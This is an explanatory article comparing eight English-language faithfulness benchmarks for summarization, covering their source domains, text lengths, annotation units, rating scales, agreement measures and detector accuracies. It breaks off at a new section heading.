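# Faithfulness benchmarks for summarization: how their texts, lengths, annotation units and rating scales differ

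## What a faithfulness benchmark contains, and the eight datasets

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to shorten a text, such as a news article, a chat or a scientific paper. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source. Abstractive systems, which include today's large language models (LLMs), put the content into new words and sometimes change facts or add new ones. A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if its source text supports every statement in it. A faithfulness benchmark is a collection of source texts and summaries in which people have recorded whether each summary is faithful. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how often summarizers produce unfaithful summaries and to test detectors, the automatic methods for finding them.

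People have to do the labelling because the traditional automatic scores miss this kind of error. The best known, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. *DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) gives an example from a chat in which Ola is running late and Kurt asks her to call him. A summarizer produced "Kurt will call her", which reverses who makes the call. Its summary still scored well above the best average ROUGE score that any system had then reached on that dataset, because it contained nearly all the right words.

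### Faithful is not the same as true

Take a short source text, condensed from one that Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use for their examples. The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014. Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, but scientists think it unlikely that one will be ready this year. Three one-sentence summaries of it might be:

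- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. (Faithful.)
- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. (Intrinsic error.)
- China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. (Extrinsic error.)

An intrinsic error distorts information in the source. For example, the source does include the year 2014, but as the date of the outbreak. An extrinsic error adds information that the source does not contain, such as the mention of China.

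The sentence about China could well be true, but it would still be unfaithful. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) explain that a summary with correct background information from outside the source is accurate but inconsistent. A summary that correctly repeats a false claim from its source, on the other hand, is faithful. One advantage of this convention is that annotators only have to check the summary against the source. The convention also makes little difference when most of what summarizers add is wrong, as earlier work on news summaries had found. However, two of the datasets that later went into the AggreFact benchmark have a separate label for correct additions.

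Annotators also need to know how much they may infer. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) accepts a statement if it is "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by the source. Annotators may disagree about what is "heavily implied". For example, "There will be no COVID-19 vaccine this year" goes a little further than the vaccine text's "unlikely", so two careful readers could label it differently.

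### One item, two uses

Each item in a benchmark consists of a source text, a summary and a human label. The source usually comes from an existing summarization dataset, and the summary is usually written by a model. Reading the source takes up much of an annotator's time, so collectors usually include many summaries of each source. SummEval has 16 for every article and TofuEval has 15 for every dialogue. This makes a benchmark look larger than it is. SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles, and a detector that misinterprets one article may get many items wrong.

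According to Krishna and colleagues, such data is mainly used to rank summarizers, by averaging the human labels for each system's summaries, and to test automatic measures, by comparing their results on the same summaries with those labels. Ranking requires summaries that the systems actually produced, but a test of automatic measures can also use deliberately inserted errors, as SummEdits does. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues therefore warn in the first version of the SummEdits paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), that their benchmark cannot directly show which summarizers stay faithful.

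### How to score a detector, and how to check the annotators

With yes-or-no labels, the usual score for a detector is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of faithful summaries that the detector accepts and FN the number that it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unfaithful summaries that it rejects and FP the number that it wrongly accepts. The formula averages the detector's accuracy on the two classes, which matters because the classes are often very uneven. In the yes-or-no version of SummEval that Laban and colleagues made for SummaC, about 91% of the summaries are faithful. A detector that accepts everything would have a plain accuracy of 91%, but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

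The correction also makes the score depend heavily on a small number of summaries. The test half of that dataset has 850 summaries, and the 80 or so that are unfaithful account for half of the score. A mistake or a wrong label on an unfaithful summary therefore affects the score nearly ten times as much as one on a faithful summary.

Where people gave ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers usually report a correlation between the detector's scores x and the human scores y. Pearson's version is:

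r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of items that the two scorers put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

For a system-level correlation, Gao and Wan average each summarizer's scores over all source texts and then correlate the averages, which gives one data point per summarizer. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate the scores of the different summaries of each source and then average the results over all sources. Nearly all the automatic measures they tested did better at the system level, presumably because averaging over 100 chats cancels out many individual mistakes. A high system-level correlation is therefore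 much stronger evidence that a measure can rank summarizers than that it can judge a single summary.

Balanced accuracy and correlation can also differ widely for the same detector, because a misplaced cut-off lowers balanced accuracy but has much less effect on correlation. *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested several LLMs of the time as detectors on DialSummEval. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2-Bison had almost the same correlation with the human ratings (0.58 and 0.57), but their balanced accuracies were 68.4% and 55.6%. PaLM2-Bison tended to separate good summaries from bad ones, but its cut-off was too lenient. It accepted over 90% of the summaries in the upper half of the rating scale, including many rated well below perfect.

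The human labels need a check of their own. Two annotators who both call most summaries faithful will often agree by luck, so measures of agreement subtract what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of summaries faithful. They would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead: α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It suits rating scales because it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

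### CNN/DM and XSum

Two news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, supply all the texts in four of the eight benchmarks. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the human-written bullet points that accompanied them. It began as a question-answering dataset, which other researchers adapted for summarization in 2016. Its summaries are about three sentences long and copy much of their wording from the article. XSum summaries are one sentence long and rephrase far more.

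Human-written summaries are not a safe standard of faithfulness. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated CNN/DM summaries for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The human-written ones averaged 4.47, while summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article scored 4.98. Many of the bullet points in the human-written summaries contained links and teasers for other stories, which the article did not support.

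The choice between the two datasets has a large effect on the number of errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one factual error in 43% of the machine summaries of CNN/DM articles and in 92% of those of XSum articles. They mostly used different summarizers for the two datasets, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. The pointer-generator network, an older type of model that can copy words straight from its input, was used for both. It made errors in 26% of its CNN/DM summaries, where it often copied whole sentences, and in more than 96% of its XSum summaries.

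### The eight datasets

In SummEval (2020), crowd workers and experts rated whole summaries of CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities, of which only consistency concerns faithfulness. In FRANK (Pagnoni et al., 2021), three crowd workers marked each sentence of CNN/DM and XSum summaries as factual or not, and picked a type of error if it was not.

Laban and colleagues (2021) built the SummaC benchmark by pooling six news datasets that others had annotated and giving every summary a yes-or-no label. The same paper introduced detectors that are also called SummaC. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built on the SummaC benchmark to create AggreFact, which pools nine annotated datasets and sorts the summaries by how modern the summarizer was.

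The other four moved beyond news articles. DialSummEval (2022) applies SummEval's four ratings to summaries of short, messenger-style chats, with college students as annotators. LongEval (2023) is mainly a set of guidelines for annotating long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. They recommend judging clause-sized pieces instead of whole summaries, and suggest that judging a sample of the pieces is often enough. Their dataset is small, with 120 annotated summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, because its purpose was to test this advice.

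For SummEdits (2023), annotators first checked a small set of summaries from ten domains. An LLM then made many small edits to each summary, and the annotators judged whether each edit had introduced an error. In *TofuEval* (2024), Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues had professional linguists label each sentence in LLM summaries of interviews and city council meetings. Each summary covers only one topic from the conversation.

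SummaC and AggreFact reuse old annotations, while the other six datasets use newly collected ones. The mean source lengths in the table come from a comparison in *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark. The table also includes a second figure for FRANK from the TofuEval paper.

| Dataset | Year | Source datasets | Domains | Text type | Mean source length (words) | Summaries | Unit of annotation | Scale | Annotators |
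|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 2020 | CNN/DM | News | Articles | 408 | 1,600 | Whole summary | 1 to 5 | 5 crowd workers and 3 experts per summary |
| FRANK | 2021 | CNN/DM, XSum | News | Articles | 528 or 595 | 2,250 | Sentence | Yes or no, plus error type | 3 crowd workers per sentence |
| SummaC | 2021 | Six annotated sets from CNN/DM and XSum | News | Articles | 583 | 10,829 | Whole summary, after conversion | Yes or no | Mixed |
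| AggreFact | 2022 | Nine annotated sets from CNN/DM and XSum | News | Articles | 496 | 9,319 | Whole summary, after conversion | Yes or no | Mixed |
| DialSummEval | 2022 | SAMSum | Everyday chat | Dialogues | 130 | 1,400 | Whole summary | 1 to 5 | 3 college students |
| LongEval | 2023 | SQuALITY, PubMed | Science fiction, biomedicine | Stories and articles | 4,917 | 120 | Clause | Yes or no, averaged to a percentage | 3 freelancers per clause |
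| SummEdits | 2023 | BillSum, SAMSum, SciTLDR, QMSum, ECTSum and five other collections | News, podcasts, law, chat, drama, science, meetings, finance, sales emails, sales calls | Mixed | 705 | 6,348 | Whole summary | Yes or no, borderline cases removed | 2 professionals, with help from 3 of the paper's authors |
| TofuEval | 2024 | MediaSum, MeetingBank | Interviews, council meetings | Dialogues | 950 | 1,479 | Sentence | Yes or no | Professional linguists |

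Some of these figures are inconsistent. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues report 16 systems and 100 articles, which makes 1,600 summaries, but their list of human ratings has 17 systems, and the SummaC version of the dataset has 1,700 summaries. The TofuEval paper reports 1,479 summaries, although 1,500 minus the 23 that annotators threw out leaves 1,477. Lee and colleagues count nine domains in SummEdits, while the original paper has ten. They also describe its scale as three-valued, which is true of the annotation but not of the finished benchmark. More serious than these small errors, the TofuEval paper's comparison lists only crowd workers as SummEval's annotators. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the crowd workers' ratings and the experts', and used the experts' ratings to test automatic measures, so SummEval users need to know which set they have.

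The eight datasets also overlap. SummaC includes both SummEval and FRANK, and AggreFact takes both from SummaC, minus duplicates. A detector that suits SummEval will therefore look good on SummEval, SummaC and AggreFact, so agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent benchmarks.

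## Domains and types of text: news, dialogue, science, law and fiction

SummEval, FRANK, SummaC and AggreFact contain only summaries of news. News summaries make up about three quarters of the summaries in the table above (24,817 of 33,345), although the pooled benchmarks count many of them a second or third time. Of the remaining 8,500 or so, about 5,500 are the edited summaries in SummEdits. The other 3,000 or so are unedited summaries by people or summarizers, and nearly all of them come from 200 conversations: 100 chats in DialSummEval and 100 interviews and meetings in TofuEval.

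All eight benchmarks are also in English. More recent work covers a wider range of domains and languages. For example, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes news, medical literature, reports, bookings, meetings and interviews in two languages.

### News contains at least two tasks

A shared domain does not guarantee a shared task. FRANK's CNN/DM and XSum summaries differed not only in their error rates (43% and 92%) but also in the kinds of error they contained. Pagnoni and colleagues sorted the errors into seven types:

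- a wrong predicate (the vaccine was "rejected" instead of approved)
- a wrong entity
- a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place
- a pronoun or other reference that is wrong or refers to nothing
- a wrong link between statements, such as a false order of events
- information from outside the article
- grammar so broken that the sentence has no clear meaning

In CNN/DM summaries, the most common errors were wrong entities and bad references. In one example of a bad reference, a summary reports the approval of the Ebola vaccine and then continues with "They say", although it has mentioned nobody who could be "they". In XSum summaries, the most common errors were outside information and wrong entities. XSum had no reference or linking errors because its summaries have only one sentence.

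Better summarizers also reduced errors much less on XSum than on CNN/DM. On CNN/DM, two models with large-scale pretraining, BERTSum and BART, made errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, while the older Bottom-Up system made errors in 62%. On XSum, even the best model made errors in 83% of its summaries.

For a detector, CNN/DM and XSum differ mainly in how much it can learn from the wording. A word that doesn't appear in the source article is a useful warning sign in a CNN/DM summary, but even faithful XSum summaries contain many such words. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, still uses one older test set of each kind and notes that word overlap is a weaker cue on XSum.

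Mixing the two also lets a detector score well without checking any facts. A detector could accept every CNN/DM summary in FRANK and reject every XSum summary just by counting sentences. Based on the error rates above, it would accept about 90% of the faithful summaries and reject about 63% of the unfaithful ones, a balanced accuracy of about 77%. Pagnoni and colleagues control for the dataset when they compute correlations, and anyone who uses FRANK as a yes-or-no test should do something similar.

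### What dialogue changes

A news article usually has one narrator and standard grammar. In a conversation, several people speak informally, ask questions, give opinions and change their minds. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, point out that a summarizer of dialogue has to gather information scattered over many turns and turn "I" and "you" into a third-person account. It can therefore put events in the wrong order or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

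A summary can also present something a speaker said as a fact, which Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion. In one example, an AI assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that the assistant began looking one up, although the conversation shows only that it said so. Annotators found this kind of error in 20.8% of 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Ramnath and colleagues call the category subjective and consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in, for example, a conversation between a bank and a client. Two benchmarks could therefore label the same sentence differently even if both sets of annotators are careful.

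The chats in DialSummEval come from SAMSum, a collection of over 16,000 messenger-style conversations. Gao and Wan included a baseline that copies the first three utterances of a chat. It averaged 4.09 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.98 for the same approach on SummEval's news articles. One likely reason is that a message can be misleading without the reply that answers or corrects it. The two benchmarks had different annotators, so the gap is only suggestive.

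FactCC and DAE did poorly on these chats. Both test whether the source implies the summary, FactCC sentence by sentence and DAE through the grammatical relations between words. Their summary-level correlations with the consistency ratings were only 0.19 and 0.29. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, reached 0.44. Gao and Wan suspect that FactCC and DAE scored low because their training texts differed from dialogue and because they had to split summaries into sentences.

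The SummEdits paper by Laban and colleagues reports that DAE had a balanced accuracy of 76.0% on AggreFact, a news benchmark, but 56.2% on DialSummEval, a dialogue benchmark, while GPT-4 fell only from 73.6% to 68.4%. The benchmarks differ in much more than domain, so these drops do not measure the effect of dialogue alone. But both models faced the same differences, so those differences cannot easily explain why DAE lost about 20 points and GPT-4 only about 5.

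### Interviews and council meetings in TofuEval

SAMSum chats are short and mostly about everyday plans. For TofuEval, Tang and colleagues chose longer, more formal conversations, taking 50 NPR and CNN interviews from MediaSum and 50 meetings from MeetingBank. The transcripts are 800 to 1,200 words long and have about five speakers on average.

They then asked an LLM to name three topics in each transcript, and asked five LLMs (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM) to each summarize every topic in under 50 words, though many summaries were longer. This produced 1,500 summaries (100 transcripts × 3 topics × 5 LLMs).

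The LLM was supposed to name main topics, but annotators judged about a quarter of them to be marginal, meaning the conversation barely covered them. Tang and colleagues kept these because readers may also want to know about minor topics. Marginal topics led to more unfaithful summaries, and especially to more extrinsic errors. When a transcript contained little about a topic, most of the models added information from outside the transcript. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this much less. It often summarized something else in the transcript instead, and occasionally stated that the document did not discuss the topic.

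Detectors caught errors more easily on marginal topics than on main ones. On single sentences from the interviews, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 64.9% for main topics and 80.2% for marginal ones. For the council meetings, the figures were 67.5% and 90.3%. The type of topic therefore made a larger difference than whether the source was an interview or a meeting. Tang and colleagues think errors on main topics are harder to catch because those summaries contain fewer additions from outside the source, which detectors catch relatively well.

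Their taxonomy of errors extends an earlier one for SAMSum chats and has seven types: extrinsic information, misreferencing (linking a fact to the wrong person or thing), opinion stated as fact, reasoning errors, wrong tense or modality, contradiction, and subtle shifts in meaning. Three of their examples show what long conversations add:

- **Opinion stated as fact.** A summary states that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves. In the transcript, this is the opinion of a travel expert.
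- **Wrong modality.** A summary states that a judge has allowed thousands of students to potentially graduate. In the source, the ruling only could allow it.
- **Reasoning error.** A summary states that three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs. The source gives 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which makes 100,000.

FRANK's error types would cover the second example, because they count modality as a circumstance, but they have no separate type for an opinion presented as fact. A detector could therefore do well on all of them and still be untested on an error that matters a lot in interviews.

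Ramnath and colleagues object that TofuEval's "contradiction" type is unclear, since a sentence with a wrong name or tense also contradicts the source. This is a fair criticism of the short definition, but the longer one in the appendix limits the type to sentences that reverse the meaning through a negation or an opposite word. The problem affects only counts of error types, because the yes-or-no labels don't depend on the taxonomy.

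### Science, fiction and law

LongEval uses science fiction stories from SQuALITY and biomedical articles from PubMed, which differ in much the same way as XSum and CNN/DM. Krishna and colleagues report that 16% of the two-word sequences in SQuALITY's summaries also appear in the story, compared with 54% for PubMed.

The summarizers copied more from the biomedical articles than people did. The overlap was 87% for LongT5 and 74% for BigBird-PEGASUS, two models for long inputs. LongT5's summaries also scored higher for faithfulness than the human-written ones, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to the copying. For half of the summaries, they therefore blocked the models from copying any six-word sequence, which brought the overlap down to about the human level. Without such a step, a benchmark of technical articles may mostly reward copying.

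Technical domains also limit who can annotate. Thirteen of the papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey mentioned that long summaries need expert annotators, especially in fields like biomedicine. For LongEval, Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers with experience analyzing biomedical articles, and a separate group with backgrounds in English, creative writing or education for the stories.

Law is the least covered domain. The only legal texts in the eight benchmarks are roughly 40 US bills in SummEdits, so none includes court judgments or contracts.

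### Ten domains in SummEdits

SummEdits is the best of the eight for comparing domains because it uses the same procedure and the same LLM editor for every domain. It started with about 40 texts per domain, some of which failed the first check. ChatGPT wrote the sales calls and sales emails, which are fictional. Lee and colleagues count nine domains, perhaps because they treat these two as one.

The table shows the balanced accuracy (%) that Laban and colleagues reported in 2023 for three specialized detectors, GPT-4 and people. SummaC compares the summary's sentences with the source's, and QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

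| Domain | Summaries | DAE | SummaC | QAFactEval | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 668 | 58.6 | 64.4 | 72.9 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| Sales calls | 520 | 50.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Shakespeare scenes | 814 | 54.5 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 84.6 | 96.9 |
| News | 819 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Podcasts | 500 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 90.8 |
| Messenger chats | 664 | 59.5 | 54.7 | 66.3 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
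| Research abstracts | 466 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 82.4 | 89.3 |
| Meetings | 431 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 62.4 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
| Sales emails | 613 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 64.2 | 80.1 | 87.4 |
| US bills | 853 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 87.5 |

QAFactEval falls from 74.6% on news to 54.4% on bills, which is only slightly better than guessing. Laban and colleagues write that all three specialized detectors do best on news, and suggest that the developers calibrated them to news. Their results support the claim for DAE and QAFactEval, though QAFactEval's lead on news over earnings calls is less than two points. SummaC scores higher on earnings calls (64.4%) than on news (62.1%). The pattern is therefore weaker than the paper implies.

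The human scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's because the annotators could see the original, verified summary next to each edited version, while GPT-4 had only the source and the edited summary. When Laban and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the original summary, its score rose from 71.1% to 85.5% on bills, close to the human 87.5%, and from 84.6% to 96.6% on Shakespeare. GPT-4 could usually tell whether an edit had changed the meaning, and its main difficulty was checking the summary against a bill or a scene from a play.

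A domain label also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark contains the errors typical of that domain. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reproduces a SummEdits item in which Ann asks Mike to buy butter, then finds milk in the fridge. In one unfaithful version, the butter is replaced with ghee. In another, the butter is unsalted and there is no milk. An editor could make changes like these to a summary of any kind of text, and they do not test whether a detector can track who said what.

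### Detectors in unfamiliar domains since 2025

More recent studies confirm that results on one kind of text can poorly predict results on another. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested detectors on hotel highlights, short selling points that an LLM writes from hotel descriptions and reviews. They correlated each detector's score with the share of people who saw an error, using 120 pairs of texts with about 20 usable human judgments each.

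Counting how many words of a highlight also appear in the description gave a correlation of 0.63, better than most of the trained methods. An older natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text follows from another, reached only 0.08. A newer NLI model with more training data reached 0.67, so the older model's low score doesn't show that the NLI approach is unsuited to hotels. Word counting probably did well because of the kind of error involved, since a made-up river view adds words that aren't in the description. Word counting would be less useful for XSum.

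Schmidtová and colleagues also asked crowd workers and LLMs to mark the exact location of errors in 496 highlights. Two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315 marks. GPT-4o made 556, often with nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini made very few, though these were accurate. The human marks are a weak standard, because only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when experts at the company reviewed a sample of the marks, slightly over half were not errors. In this domain, phrases like "a local gem" are acceptable even if nothing in the description supports them, whereas a strict annotator of news summaries might reject them.

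Legal texts remain difficult for specialized detectors. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) took summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should not affect their faithfulness, for example with synonyms or logically equivalent negations, and compared the scores of six detectors before and after. BARTScore was fairly stable on the other texts, but its scores on the judgments dropped after nearly every kind of rewriting. AlignScore, a detector trained on several related tasks, also dropped sharply on the judgments. The study collected no new human labels, so it shows that the scores are unstable but not how often the detectors are wrong.

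The evidence in biomedicine is mixed. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a small detector on general texts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 on summaries but 0.52 on a set of biomedical claims. Those claims are not summaries, so the lower score could reflect the change in task as well as the change in domain.

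A large model did much better in *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. However, the sample is small, and raw agreement can be high if most claims are correct and the judge accepts nearly all of them.

These differences matter when researchers use a detector to compare summarizers across domains. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) reports SummaC scores of 0.531 for summaries of SAMSum chats, 0.102 for PubMed articles and 0.093 for patents, and concludes that models have difficulty staying accurate on technical content. The lower scores may reflect worse summaries, but they could also arise because SummaC handles technical language poorly. Even the higher score for chats is doubtful, since SummaC's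 balanced accuracy on the SAMSum part of SummEdits was only 54.7%.

Researchers still use SummaC on texts very different from news. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), for instance, applies it to English summaries of Indian court judgments. The most similar texts in the eight benchmarks are US bills, on which SummaC scored 55.7%.

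## Length of the source and of the summary

A longer source gives an annotator or detector more text to search for each claim, and a longer summary contains more claims to check. Source length matters most when a claim is unsupported, because one supporting passage is enough to confirm a claim, but a careful annotator has to rule out every passage in the source before rejecting it.

Longer sources don't always have longer summaries. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, pooled eight annotated datasets of long summaries. The government reports are about half as long as one set of scientific papers (an average of 2,353 words versus 4,806), but their summaries are nearly three times as long (449 words versus 165).

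### Source lengths and what the averages hide

The mean source lengths given earlier hide very different ranges, which Lee and colleagues also report (in words):

| Dataset | Mean | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialSummEval | 130 | 24 | 488 |
| SummEval | 408 | 106 | 587 |
| AggreFact | 496 | 8 | 11,667 |
| FRANK | 528 | 108 | 1,258 |
| SummaC | 583 | 8 | 11,667 |
| SummEdits | 705 | 39 | 2,569 |
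| TofuEval | 950 | 710 | 1,199 |
| LongEval | 4,917 | 1,009 | 12,319 |

The four news benchmarks have similar mean source lengths, but the range is much wider in some than in others. SummEval's articles all have fewer than 600 words, while SummaC's sources run from 8 to 11,667 words. The shortest can support hardly any summary, and the longest is close to the longest text in LongEval. AggreFact has the same extremes because it reuses SummaC's data. Neither SummaC nor AggreFact is a test of long documents, however. SummaC's sources average 583 words, so at most one in ten can be longer than 5,830 words, and the real share is probably far smaller.

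A mean length can also fall between those of two groups of texts. LongEval, for example, combines biomedical articles with much longer stories. A table by Krishna and colleagues gives average lengths of 3,092 words for the articles and 5,194 for the stories in the datasets they come from. The paper's running text swaps the two figures.

A benchmark's articles aren't always typical in length of the dataset it samples. Krishna and colleagues put the average CNN/DM article at about 800 words. The longest article in SummEval, which samples CNN/DM, has 587 words, so if both figures are right, all of SummEval's articles are shorter than the CNN/DM average.

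Published mean source lengths sometimes disagree. Lee and colleagues give 528 words for FRANK, while Tang and colleagues give 595. The two papers agree exactly on the other six benchmarks that both list, so different word-counting methods are unlikely to explain the gap. They may have averaged over different texts. For example, one paper may have counted each article once, and the other once for each of its summaries.

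The disagreement over LongEval is larger. Wan and colleagues count 5,946 words per story and 3,299 per biomedical article, while Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, count 7,457 and 3,888. The two papers' figures for the summaries are almost the same, so they may have used different versions of the source texts. The gap doesn't matter when comparing LongEval with SummEval, but it could matter when checking whether the texts fit within a particular detector's input limit.

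### Summary lengths

Krishna and colleagues report that human-written summaries average 24 words in XSum, 60 in CNN/DM, 205 in PubMed and 227 in SQuALITY. The machine summaries in the news benchmarks are also short. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports an average of 3.26 sentences per summary in the CNN/DM part of AggreFact. In TofuEval, summaries average 2.7 sentences, and their average length ranges from 44 to 73 words, depending on the summarizer and the type of conversation.

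LongEval's machine summaries are unusually long, averaging about 390 words for the stories and 190 for the biomedical articles. An average story summary is more than six times as long as a typical CNN/DM summary and about 16 times as long as one from XSum.

Longer summaries have more chances to contain an error, but in TofuEval, Tang and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.18) between a model's average summary length and its share of unfaithful summaries. With only five models and a range of 44 to 73 words, the comparison was unlikely to show a clear effect.

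### Why few long summaries have human labels

The 162 papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey appeared between June 2018 and September 2022 and used datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and 17 had it only for short summaries, which together make up the 73% mentioned earlier. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive.

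The other 44 papers contain little reusable data. Most annotated fewer than 50 summaries. Thirty-three used several annotators per summary, but only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed, and only two released the raw judgments. When Krishna and colleagues asked for the human evaluations of PubMed summaries, some researchers replied that they had lost access to them or could not share them for compliance reasons. The pooled benchmarks of 2021 and 2022 contain only news partly because they could include only annotations that had already been released.

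Tang and colleagues also avoided longer conversations in TofuEval, partly because they might not fit in every model's context window and partly because they would have been harder for people to check.

### Judging half of a summary

Judging every clause-sized unit of a summary gave steadier scores than rating the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the work. For the first, they took complete annotations, in which three people had judged every unit, kept a random share of each annotator's judgments, and compared the resulting scores with the full ones.

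With half of the judgments, Kendall's tau between the reduced and full scores was 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means that both sets of scores put about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the 0.89. Annotators also disagreed more, and the standard deviation between them rose by 30% to 40%. On PubMed, when annotators judged 30% of the units or fewer, their scores varied more than ratings of whole summaries.

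The test may overstate how well judging only half the units would work in practice, for two reasons. First, the reduced scores reuse judgments from the full scores, so some correlation is built in. Second, each annotator had a different random sample. Three people who each judge a random half together cover about 88% of the units, so a single annotator judging half would probably do worse.

The method also depends on errors being common, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a summary has 20 units and one annotator checks 10 of them at random. The chance of missing every error is 50% if there is one error, 24% if there are two and 11% if there are three. Missing a summary's only error raises a percentage score slightly but changes a yes-or-no label from unfaithful to faithful.

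*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) makes this point more generally about AI-generated documents. If the number of checks stays fixed while the number of claims grows, finding no errors becomes weaker evidence that the whole document is correct. If a document contains one false claim, checking ten claims has a 50% chance of finding it among 20 claims, but only a 10% chance among 100.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues could argue that summarizers made many errors, but this is less true of newer ones. In the long texts of UniSumEval, which include summaries by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, Zhong and Litman count 392 unfaithful sentences out of 5,299, or about 7%. If annotators judge only part of each summary, that part also has to be chosen at random. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors are more common towards the end of long outputs, so annotators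 who judged only the first half of each summary would miss many of them.

### Highlighting passages in the source

The other way to save work was to highlight the source passages most relevant to each unit. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 units of human-written story summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators then looked for the errors with no highlights, with highlights from an automatic tool called SuperPAL, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

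| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median seconds per unit | Median seconds, first five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights did not make annotators more accurate, and they saved time only on the first few units. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to annotators getting to know the story as they work through a summary, so that they need less help later. The timings also suggest that annotators spend much of the time a long source requires at the start, and that each further claim adds a smaller amount.

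Even hand-chosen highlights did not raise accuracy, so poor automatic highlights can't fully explain the lack of improvement. The top three suggestions from SuperPAL, the best of eight tools, included only 61% of the correct source sentences.

The finding that highlights help when a summary is mostly correct or nearly copied comes from a questionnaire of five annotators, not from this experiment. It makes sense, because an invented claim has no supporting passage to highlight. Three of the five said highlights were not enough to judge by, and the other two said they were sometimes enough for the stories. Nearly all five annotators also searched the source for keywords.

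For UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, and also showed annotators an AI model's judgment and explanation.

### Detectors that have to split the source

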